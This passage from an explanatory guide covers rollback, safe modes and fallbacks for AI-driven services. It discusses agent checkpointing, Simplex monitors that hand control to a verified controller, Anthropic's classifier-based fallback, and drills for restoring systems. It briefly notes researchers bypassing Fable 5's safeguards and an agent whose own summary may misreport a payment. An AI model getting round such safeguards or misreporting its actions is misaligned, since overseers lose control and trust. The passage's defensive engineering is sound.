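Rollback is still valuable, particularly for long tasks where an early mistake spoils later work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that saves the agent's conversation and working files together before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint, then adds the summary.

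In one test, agents had to repair a software library and catalogue some data files, six of them deliberately broken. Running the catalogue tool with the wrong setting overwrote the broken files. An agent without rollback tried to recreate them but could not reproduce their exact contents, and met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another agent restarted the task 26 times, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs each time. Its last attempt met 8 requirements. An agent with AgentRewind returned to the point just before it ran the tool, changed the setting and met all 10.

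Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, while starting again after each failure lowered it to 70.8%. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82-task benchmark themselves around long tasks with related requirements, including many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, so the smaller gain may be a better guide to everyday work. When they continued 50 failed runs from the point of failure, 30% succeeded with AgentRewind, compared with 8% without it.

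Removing parts of the system had a surprisingly large effect on the 82 tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Without the summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the three incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. If the agent's conversation is rolled back but its files are not, it has to work with changes it has no record of making. Without the summary, it may repeat the mistake that prompted the rollback.

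*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives more attention to what the summary should contain. A language model reviews the agent's progress at intervals, or when the agent asks for help, and decides whether to roll back. If it decides to, it looks for the latest checkpoint from before the obstacle arose, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent's memory retains the goal, facts about the environment, the routes that earlier attempts took and the reason for the last failure, but not the agent's current situation. For example, if an agent takes a key from a drawer and later returns to a checkpoint from before it opened the drawer, it should remember where the key is but not think it is still holding it.

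The researchers tested the method on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions, using three models. Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best rival method's, depending on the model. It lost in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 points, to a rival that reflected on failures without restoring anything.

On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent succeeded 67.9% of the time. The success rate was 70.5% when the agent kept the lessons without rolling back, and 69.4% when it rolled back without keeping the lessons. Doing both raised the rate to 76.8%, a gain of 8.9 points, which is more than twice the two separate gains combined.

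These tests took place in environments where the system could restore most of what the agent had changed. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so an agent like the shop's needs one more rule about memory:

| What the agent knew before the restore | Still true afterwards? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| It has saved a new returns form | No, because the old file is back | Remove it |
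| The payment service rejects amounts that contain a comma | Yes | Keep it as a lesson |
| It has paid refund-7731 | Yes, because the money has gone | Add it to the restored record |

The shop's software should look up the payment with the payment service, or in a log outside the checkpoint, before the agent resumes work. It should not rely on the agent's own summary, because the model might leave the payment out or get it wrong.

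## Building a safe mode that does not need the faulty model

Restoring weights, memories and an agent's records takes time, and customers still want answers in the meantime. A safe mode can serve them until the repair is ready, or permanently if no repair is possible, but only if it works without the faulty model. OpenAI's system-prompt patch for GPT-4o was not a safe mode, because the faulty model still wrote the answers.

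### Six kinds of fallback

The table lists an operator's main choices, from the most capable to the least.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Faults it may share with the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Its own weights, suitable prompts and enough server capacity | Similar training errors, false memories, a bad search index, an outage at the same provider |
| Frozen simple model | The input features it trained on | Corrupted inputs and drift |
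| Fixed rules | A few inputs, and somebody who keeps the limits up to date | Corrupted inputs, if the rules read them |
| Human handling | Enough trained staff with access to the records | False records, and bad advice if staff still see the model's suggestions |
| Refusal of some requests | A reliable way to recognise them | Any fault that affects the requests it still accepts |
| Shutdown | A switch that the model cannot block, and customers who can manage without the service | Almost none, though tasks already queued elsewhere may still run |

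Switching to another model keeps most of the service going, but the new model may be less independent than it looks. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) questions the common belief that diversity makes software robust. If the shop replaces its support assistant with a model from a different company, the new model will still read the note that a customer may return her boots at any time. A second model fine-tuned on the same conversations would be a particularly poor fallback.

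To detect fraud, a bank might keep a frozen simple model, such as a weighted sum of ten inputs with weights fitted last year. Like the courier company's old model, it still receives any corrupted inputs. If the bank's payment software starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, both the simple model and a rule that blocks anything above 5,000 will misjudge most payments, because a $60 payment will appear as 6,000. A fallback should therefore use as few inputs as possible, preferably from their original source.

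Employees can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but there may not be enough employees. If the shop's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and an employee can handle 50, the shop needs 40 employees to replace it. If the shop bought the assistant to save on support staff, it probably doesn't have that many.

Refusing only the risky requests keeps more of the service running than a shutdown does. The shop could refuse refunds and still answer questions about shoe sizes. However, if the faulty model decides which messages are refund requests, the safe mode depends on it. It is better to remove the assistant's permission to issue refunds, because then it can't issue one even if the model fails to recognise a refund request.

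### The Simplex architecture

Vehicle and aircraft engineers can sometimes prove that a fallback will take over in time. Their standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in the 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They give the list to the fast program first, and a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. Another verified component then checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts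 it instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

This works because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. A steering command is harder to check, since the right command on a dry road may be wrong on ice. Simplex checks instead whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command:

1. Engineers set the safety limits, such as never touching an obstacle, and build a simple controller that they can verify.
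2. They work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle within those limits indefinitely.
3. In every control period, usually a fraction of a second, the capable controller proposes an action.
4. A monitor predicts where that action would leave the vehicle.
5. If the vehicle would still be in a recoverable state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while the vehicle can still recover.
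6. The monitor returns control to the capable controller once the vehicle is safely away from the limits.

Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state and u the proposed action. Let F(x, u) be the set of all states the vehicle might pass through during the next control period, allowing for wind, slippery roads and other disturbances. The capable controller may act only if

**F(x, u) ⊆ R**

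which means that every one of those states is recoverable. A vehicle that starts in R then never leaves it. Any action the monitor allows keeps it in R, and the simple controller keeps it there by definition. The argument makes no assumption about how the capable controller works, so that controller can be a neural network nobody fully understands.

Suppose a van is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by 10. The capable controller has a fault and wants to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every tenth of a second:

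| Time | Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 | 11.50 m | 10.00 m |
| 0.1 s | 10.2 | 10.49 m | 10.40 m |
| 0.2 s, if the van goes on accelerating | 10.4 | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |

At the start, the monitor allows the acceleration because a tenth of a second later the van will still be able to stop before the wall. At 0.1 seconds, it predicts the outcome in the bottom row, blocks further acceleration and hands control to the simple controller, which stops the van 9 centimetres from the wall. If the monitor had checked only the van's current state, it would have allowed another tenth of a second of acceleration, and then the brakes could not have prevented a crash.

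Nine centimetres is too little to rely on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common practice of adding a margin by shrinking the recoverable set according to how fast the state can change and how long a control period lasts. If the margin is too large, the simple controller takes over when it doesn't need to.

The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha explains that the main controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the simpler one could keep it stable. The main controller therefore has to avoid some manoeuvres that it could otherwise perform safely.

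### What the proof depends on

Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have allowed for. Sensors are a weak point. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a design in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data, so a wrong speed reading could mislead them both.

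The monitor's prediction also has to be accurate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) used Simplex to keep a delivery robot within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. Predicting one control period ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the paper's proof. It took a more realistic simulation and tests with the real robot to find out how far ahead the monitor should predict when the robot didn't follow those equations exactly.

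They also made the design less cautious. Whether a robot can recover depends partly on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature. The monitor checks only the bends just ahead, which allows the capable controller more actions than a single set covering every possible path would. The robot also has several simple controllers, and the monitor allows an action if any of them could recover from it. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when they used a capable controller that had learned by imitation and had no safety proof.

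Returning control needs a rule of its own, or the system may switch back and forth at the boundary. Jäger and colleagues use a number V(x) that measures how far the robot is from its proper position and direction. The simple controller provably brings the robot back to its path whenever V(x) is at most c. The capable controller regains control only when

**V(x) ≤ αc**

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the robot has to get well inside the region before the switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead keeps the simple controller in charge for a minimum time.

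Switching controllers abruptly can also cause problems, so *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes using a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average may steer straight into it.

Some simple controllers are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the simple controller. In its simulated case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision. But such checks have to finish in time, and Jäger and colleagues see a risk that they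 won't on small onboard computers.

### Why open-ended language has no recoverable set

The van's safety depends on two numbers, its speed and its distance from the wall, and physics predicts both. Nobody has a comparable description of a conversation. It would have to include what the customer already knows and what she will do with the answer, and no equation predicts either. People also disagree about which outcomes are unsafe. An email that reveals a secret does its damage as soon as somebody reads it, so a simpler system may have no chance to recover afterwards.

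No single simple response is always safe. Refusing to answer does little harm when the question is about boots, but it could be dangerous when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

Parts of a language system can still have strict limits. Suppose the shop allows its assistant to refund no more than $2,000 a day. Before each payment, ordinary code adds the proposed refund to the day's total and passes the request to staff if the sum is over the limit. This is a small version of Simplex, in which the recoverable states are all totals up to the limit. If every refund goes through this code, the total stays within the limit whatever the model writes, though the money may still go to the wrong customers.

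Checks like the one on the sorted list can also help. If the assistant extracts an order number from an email, a program can confirm that the order exists and belongs to that customer. The operator can't prove that a paragraph of advice is correct, so they have to rely on tests and estimates of cost.

### When rules are cheaper than a faulty model

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent and 998,000 are legitimate. Each fraud it misses costs $100, and each legitimate payment it wrongly blocks costs $5. The healthy model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate payments. A set of fixed rules catches 50% and wrongly blocks 1.5%. After a bad update, the model catches only 30% and wrongly blocks 4%.

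| Who decides | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments blocked | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 400 | 4,990 | $64,950 |
| Fixed rules | 1,000 | 14,970 | $174,850 |
| Nobody (the bank approves everything) | 2,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Faulty model | 1,400 | 39,920 | $339,600 |
| Shutdown (the bank blocks everything) | 0 | 998,000 | $4,990,000 |

The rules save $164,750 a day compared with the faulty model. They cost $109,900 a day more than the healthy model because they miss 600 more frauds and block 9,980 more honest customers. This makes them useful during a week-long repair but a poor permanent replacement. Using the faulty model is worse than using no model, but a shutdown costs almost 15 times as much as keeping the faulty model running.

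For any catch rate k and wrongful-block rate b, the daily cost is

**$200,000 × (1 − k) + $4,990,000 × b**

The rules are cheaper whenever this exceeds $174,850 for the model. If the model still catches 80% of frauds, that happens once it blocks more than about 2.7% of legitimate payments. If it still blocks only 0.5%, the rules become cheaper only when its catch rate falls below about 25%. A moderate rise in wrongful blocks can therefore justify switching to the rules when a large fall in the catch rate may not, although managers may worry more about fraud.

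Staff often have to decide before they know whether the model is faulty. If p is the chance that it has the fault described above, switching to the rules makes sense when

**p × $164,750 > (1 − p) × $109,900**

or when p is above 40%. The bank doesn't need to be sure, but switching at every odd-looking chart would be expensive.

Fraudsters can also learn the rules. If they discover that the bank checks only payments above $500, they will take $499. Once the rules catch fewer than about 37% of frauds, they cost more than approving every payment. Even if they caught no fraud, they would cost less than the faulty model because they block fewer honest customers.

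Human reviewers can reduce the cost of using the rules. The rules stop 15,970 payments a day, including 1,000 frauds. Reviewing each for 3 minutes takes about 800 hours, or 100 people working eight-hour days, and costs about $24,000 at $30 an hour. If the reviewers release 90% of the legitimate payments without letting a fraud through, they save about $67,000, provided customers don't mind waiting for the review.

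### Graded restrictions on AI models

AI developers that serve their models through an API can restrict them in smaller steps than a shutdown. An early account of how they might do this is that of O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It sorts the possible restrictions into five groups:

- **Users:** block particular people, or keep access only for an approved list.
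- **Frequency:** limit the number of requests, users or applications.
- **Features:** filter answers, shorten the text that the model can consider at once, stop fine-tuning, or limit how far an agent can act alone.
- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version of the model, or cut off its access to tools.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, disconnect its servers or destroy it.

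The first four groups leave the model in service, so they work better against misuse than against a model that gives wrong answers. Halving requests halves the bad answers per hour, but each remaining request is just as likely to get one. Cutting off a faulty agent's tools can help more, because the agent then produces text that a person can check instead of acting.

The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation includes agreeing on fallbacks with downstream users, the companies that build their own services on the model. In one hypothetical case, a developer limits requests from all customers except approved safety-critical ones, such as emergency services. It then contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss alternatives.

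In another hypothetical case, attackers find ways around a model's filters, and the developer withdraws it completely. It considers keeping access for trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into their accounts. It moves safety-critical customers first, either to less capable systems or to human operators. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. They recommend warning customers in their contracts that such restrictions are possible, so that they prepare.

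### What "with fallback" means for Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now routes some requests to other models automatically. Classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise particular kinds of content, check each request. For Claude Opus 5.5, the result depends on what they find, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| What the classifier flags | What happens |
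|---|---|
| Riskier offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could also serve harmful purposes, such as some virology | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

The classifiers also check memories, files and search results, so a web page can trigger the switch even if the user's question is harmless. Users see a notice and the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Anthropic adopted such notices for some requests only after complaints. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the company apologised in June for a safeguard on another model, Claude Fable 5, that had left users to infer why an answer had changed.

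Opus 5.5 "with fallback" switches to another model only when a safety classifier refuses a request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the customer gets the error. API customers also have to turn the fallback on themselves. A shop that wants its assistant to survive an outage has to write its own code, and should include a fallback from another company, because Anthropic's fallback models are all its own.

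A fallback also needs enough capacity. According to the guide, the customer gets the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, so a fallback that works in a test with little traffic can fail when traffic is heavy. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a minute and 8% normally fall back. The fallback normally needs room for 80 requests a minute, but it will need room for all 1,000 if the operator withdraws the main model.

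The other lesson is that the capable model, like the Boeing's main controller, has to stay within what its fallback can handle. A customer can name up to three fallback models, but with few exceptions the request has to be valid for all of them. If one lacks a feature that the request uses, the API rejects the request before any model runs.

Fallback also complicates tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the top score on its index of model performance and named Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, so the score reflects both models. The effect is much larger in cybersecurity, where Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 because its classifiers switch models, according to Anthropic's report on the model's tests (its system card). The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced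 each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

Anthropic's arrangement resembles Simplex, with a capable model, a less capable one and a monitor that chooses between them. But neither language model has a safety proof, and the monitor can make mistakes. To reduce the risk of missing a harmful request, Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a safety margin. Anthropic has to judge how many harmless requests it is worth stopping, whereas engineers can calculate a van's safety margin from its speed and brakes.

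### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also shows how suddenly customers can lose a model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

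The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it removed both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The other Claude models remained available, but a customer who had chosen Mythos 5 as the fallback for Fable 5 would have lost both at once.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had found no fault that it thought justified a withdrawal, and it objected that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious interest in getting the model back into service.

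The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly different service. They had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Few could have built much that worked only with Fable 5 in the three days they had used it, so the disruption would probably have been worse after a year of use.

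### Entering, running and leaving safe mode

The fraud example can serve as a model for the procedure. The bank should prepare the first step long before it needs it.

1. Choose the triggers, and name the people who may order the switch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for faults that spread quickly and manual ones where somebody has to weigh the evidence. The healthy model blocks about 0.7% of all payments and the faulty one about 4%, so the bank could switch automatically at 3%. It knows this figure immediately, whereas customers may take weeks to report a missed fraud.

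2. Freeze learning, including any job that copies new weights into service, but go on recording payments.

3. Remove the faulty model's permissions and deal with unfinished work. The rules should decide again about payments that the model has delayed. If the faulty system is an agent, staff have to check what it has already done before anybody continues its tasks.

4. Switch the traffic. This is quickest if the rules already run in the background on every payment. The backup controller in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) works this way, continuously computing a safe response so that one is always ready. The bank also gets up-to-date figures on how well the rules perform.

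5. Tell customers and downstream users what has changed. Customers whose payments the rules block need a way to reach a person.

6. Label all the data. Every record should show that the bank was in safe mode and which rule or person made the decision. Only 1,000 of the 15,970 payments that the rules block each day are frauds. If the model later trains on these records without labels and treats every blocked payment as a fraud, it will be wrong about 94% of them, and will learn to copy the rules' mistakes.

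7. Collect some evidence that the rules would otherwise hide. A blocked payment never shows whether it would have led to a complaint. The bank could approve a random 1% of the payments that the rules would block. That is about 160 a day, including 10 frauds. The frauds cost $1,000, but the bank avoids about $750 in wrongful blocks, so the evidence costs about $250 a day.

8. Set a date for reviewing the rules. They may age or become known to fraudsters, and the $109,900 a day that they cost above the healthy model is easy to forget once the emergency is over.

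9. Test the repaired model on live payments without letting it decide any. The bank should wait for enough fraud reports to arrive before comparing it with the rules.

10. Return payments to the model in stages, with a stricter standard for leaving safe mode than for entering it. For example, the bank could enter when the model's estimated cost rises above $174,850 a day, and leave only after the repaired model has stayed below $100,000 for several days. As with the delivery robot, the gap prevents repeated switching.

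11. Resume learning last. The bank should first give safe-mode payments their correct labels where it can, and leave out the rest. If it resumes learning while the model is still taking over, it will be harder to tell whether a new problem comes from the repair or from the latest training.

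## Testing rollback and safe mode before they are needed

An operator who has written down a rollback procedure and a safe mode still doesn't know whether either will work. Both depend on things that change later, such as the inputs, the number of customers and the skills of the staff.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. The router did not use machine learning. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

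The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out a customer's order in parts, and a counter stopped it once the parts added up to the full order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server, started Power Peg and set off a continuous stream of trades.

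Staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the seven healthy servers by removing the new code. This made matters worse, because flagged orders now started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 per order.

The old code had been harmless in July, presumably because no order carried the flag until the exchange's programme began. The rollback therefore produced a combination that Knight had never tested:

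**router code (July) + incoming orders (1 August)**

Sending one flagged test order to a copy of the old router would have exposed the fault. Operators should test an old version on current inputs, because it will receive those after a rollback.

Knight was also badly prepared to stop the router. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect the router from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a crude shutdown would have been far cheaper than looking for the cause with the router running.

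### A recovery test that lost $7.5 million

Knight had tested its disaster recovery ten months earlier, over a weekend in October 2011, using test data. On Monday morning, one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. Knight had not asked whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons, and it still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

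Drill data needs to stay out of the live service. One way is to label every test record and make the live software reject any record with that label, so that a forgotten setting causes an obvious error instead of a plausible but wrong price.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis can fall back on remote human assistants when they are unsure what to do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came faster than the assistants could answer them, and some waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced these confirmations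 as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

At a hearing in March 2026, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors cited Waymo's count of 1,593 stoppages. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants and that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

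A short calculation shows why a fallback can cope with a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose that during a blackout a car drives for z minutes before it needs help, and that an assistant takes s minutes to help it. Without a lasting queue, c assistants can look after at most

**c × (z + s) / s**

cars. With 70 assistants, 6 minutes of driving and 1 minute of help, the limit is 490 cars. (The two times are invented, and the real assistants may have had cars in other cities to look after as well.) An outage that affects 50 cars keeps about 7 assistants busy. With 800 cars, all 70 assistants are busy and about 310 more cars are waiting at any moment, each for about four and a half minutes. A test with 50 cars, or even 400, would not reveal the problem.

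The operator can raise the limit by hiring assistants or by reducing how often the cars request help. In this example, 115 assistants would be enough for 800 cars, as would the original 70 if each car drove for 12 minutes between requests. Waymo took the second approach and began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This may do little in an earthquake or a flood, which could make every car request help at once for other reasons. The SFCTA notes that Waymo would not disclose how many cars it has per assistant or when it would add capacity.

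The calculation also treats each car as separate. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out in a post that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might need to free them in a particular order. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

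Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right. Stopping is a sensible safe mode for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block traffic across a city, and no test of a single car would show that problem.

### Do doctors lose the skill they fall back on?

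Staff who have worked with AI every day may have become worse at working without it, yet many operators expect them to take over if the AI fails. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The examination date then determined whether the software was on, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived.

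The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and an association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

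There are several reasons to doubt that the software caused the fall:

- The centres became much busier. Including the examinations with AI, their number rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas.
- The patients may have been different. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists.
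- Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani thought they might only have changed their habits.
- The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average by chance.
- With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. This difference may be chance, but it could mean that something other than a loss of unaided skill was lowering both rates.

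Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in a letter about the study. If the software reliably spots growths, doctors may pay more attention to other work, such as exposing every part of the bowel wall. Replying to this and other letters, the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials designed to test the effect.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

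| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for the patients and other factors, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 5 points to a small rise.

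The two studies also tested different situations. In Poland, the doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. In Norway, they worked without it for months, so any early loss of skill could have faded, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish study is closer to a safe mode, in which staff have to work well without the AI from the first day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. Operators should treat skill loss as a possibility worth measuring in their own staff.

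Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. For an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. Testing on recordings with known adenomas is more efficient, because every missed adenoma is a definite error.

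### A drill for the support assistant

The shop's support assistant has most of the parts that can go wrong. Of its 2,000 conversations a day, 200 arrive in the busiest hour. Its safe mode gives fixed answers to common questions and passes everything else to staff. A drill could go like this:

1. Set the pass limits and name the version. The shop should write down the limits before it sees any results. It should also pick an older version that it claims to be able to restore, because the newest backup is usually the easiest. Somebody who did not build the system should carry out the written instructions.

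2. Make a copy of the service with yesterday's data. The copy needs the real memory file and search index, protected as carefully as the originals. The shop should replace the payment and email services with dummies that record requests without acting on them.

3. Restore the version and time it. The clock starts when a manager gives the order and stops when the last server passes its checks. Staff compare the fingerprint of every part on every server with the list for that version. They also measure how much recent data has gone. If the shop saves memories every 15 minutes, a restore in the busiest hour can lose the notes from up to 50 conversations.

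4. Run the old version on current inputs and stored data. It should answer this week's questions, read notes that the newer version wrote, and search the current index if the shop plans to keep it. Staff plant some false notes to see whether the repair removes them. They also crash the system halfway through a refund and restart it.

5. Run the safe mode at full load. The shop replays its busiest hour, with only the staff who would normally be on duty and without suggestions from the AI. It should include the telephone line that customers would use to complain.

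6. Return to normal. Staff bring back the current version, add the records from the safe-mode period and check that no test data or settings remain in the live service. Knight lost its $7.5 million at this point.

The shop should also raise a false alarm at some unannounced time, to find out whether anybody reacts.

A yearly drill is a reasonable minimum, but the shop also needs to repeat it after any change to the inputs, the format of stored data or the number of customers. Power Peg ran again seven years after the change that broke it.

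### A sample record

The results below are invented.

| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore every server | 4 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes | Pass |
| Age of the newest restored memory | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | Pass |
| Parts that match the version list | All, on every server | System prompt was the current one | Fail |
| Correct answers to 500 recent questions | At least 475 | 481 | Pass |
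| Planted false notes that affected an answer | 0 of 50 | 3 | Fail |
| Double refunds after a crash | 0 of 100 | 0 | Pass |
| Longest wait in safe mode at full load | 10 minutes | 17 minutes | Fail |
| Test records left in the live service | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The shop fails this drill even though it met five of the eight limits. An average score would be misleading because seven of Knight's eight servers had the right code on the morning of the loss.

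The wait is long because there are too few staff. In the busiest hour, fixed answers handle 120 of the 200 conversations, and the other 80 go to staff. An employee who handles 50 conversations in an eight-hour day can handle 6.25 an hour, so ten employees can handle 62.5. That leaves 17.5 conversations waiting at the end of the hour, which will take the ten employees about 17 minutes to clear. Thirteen employees could handle all 80 within the hour.

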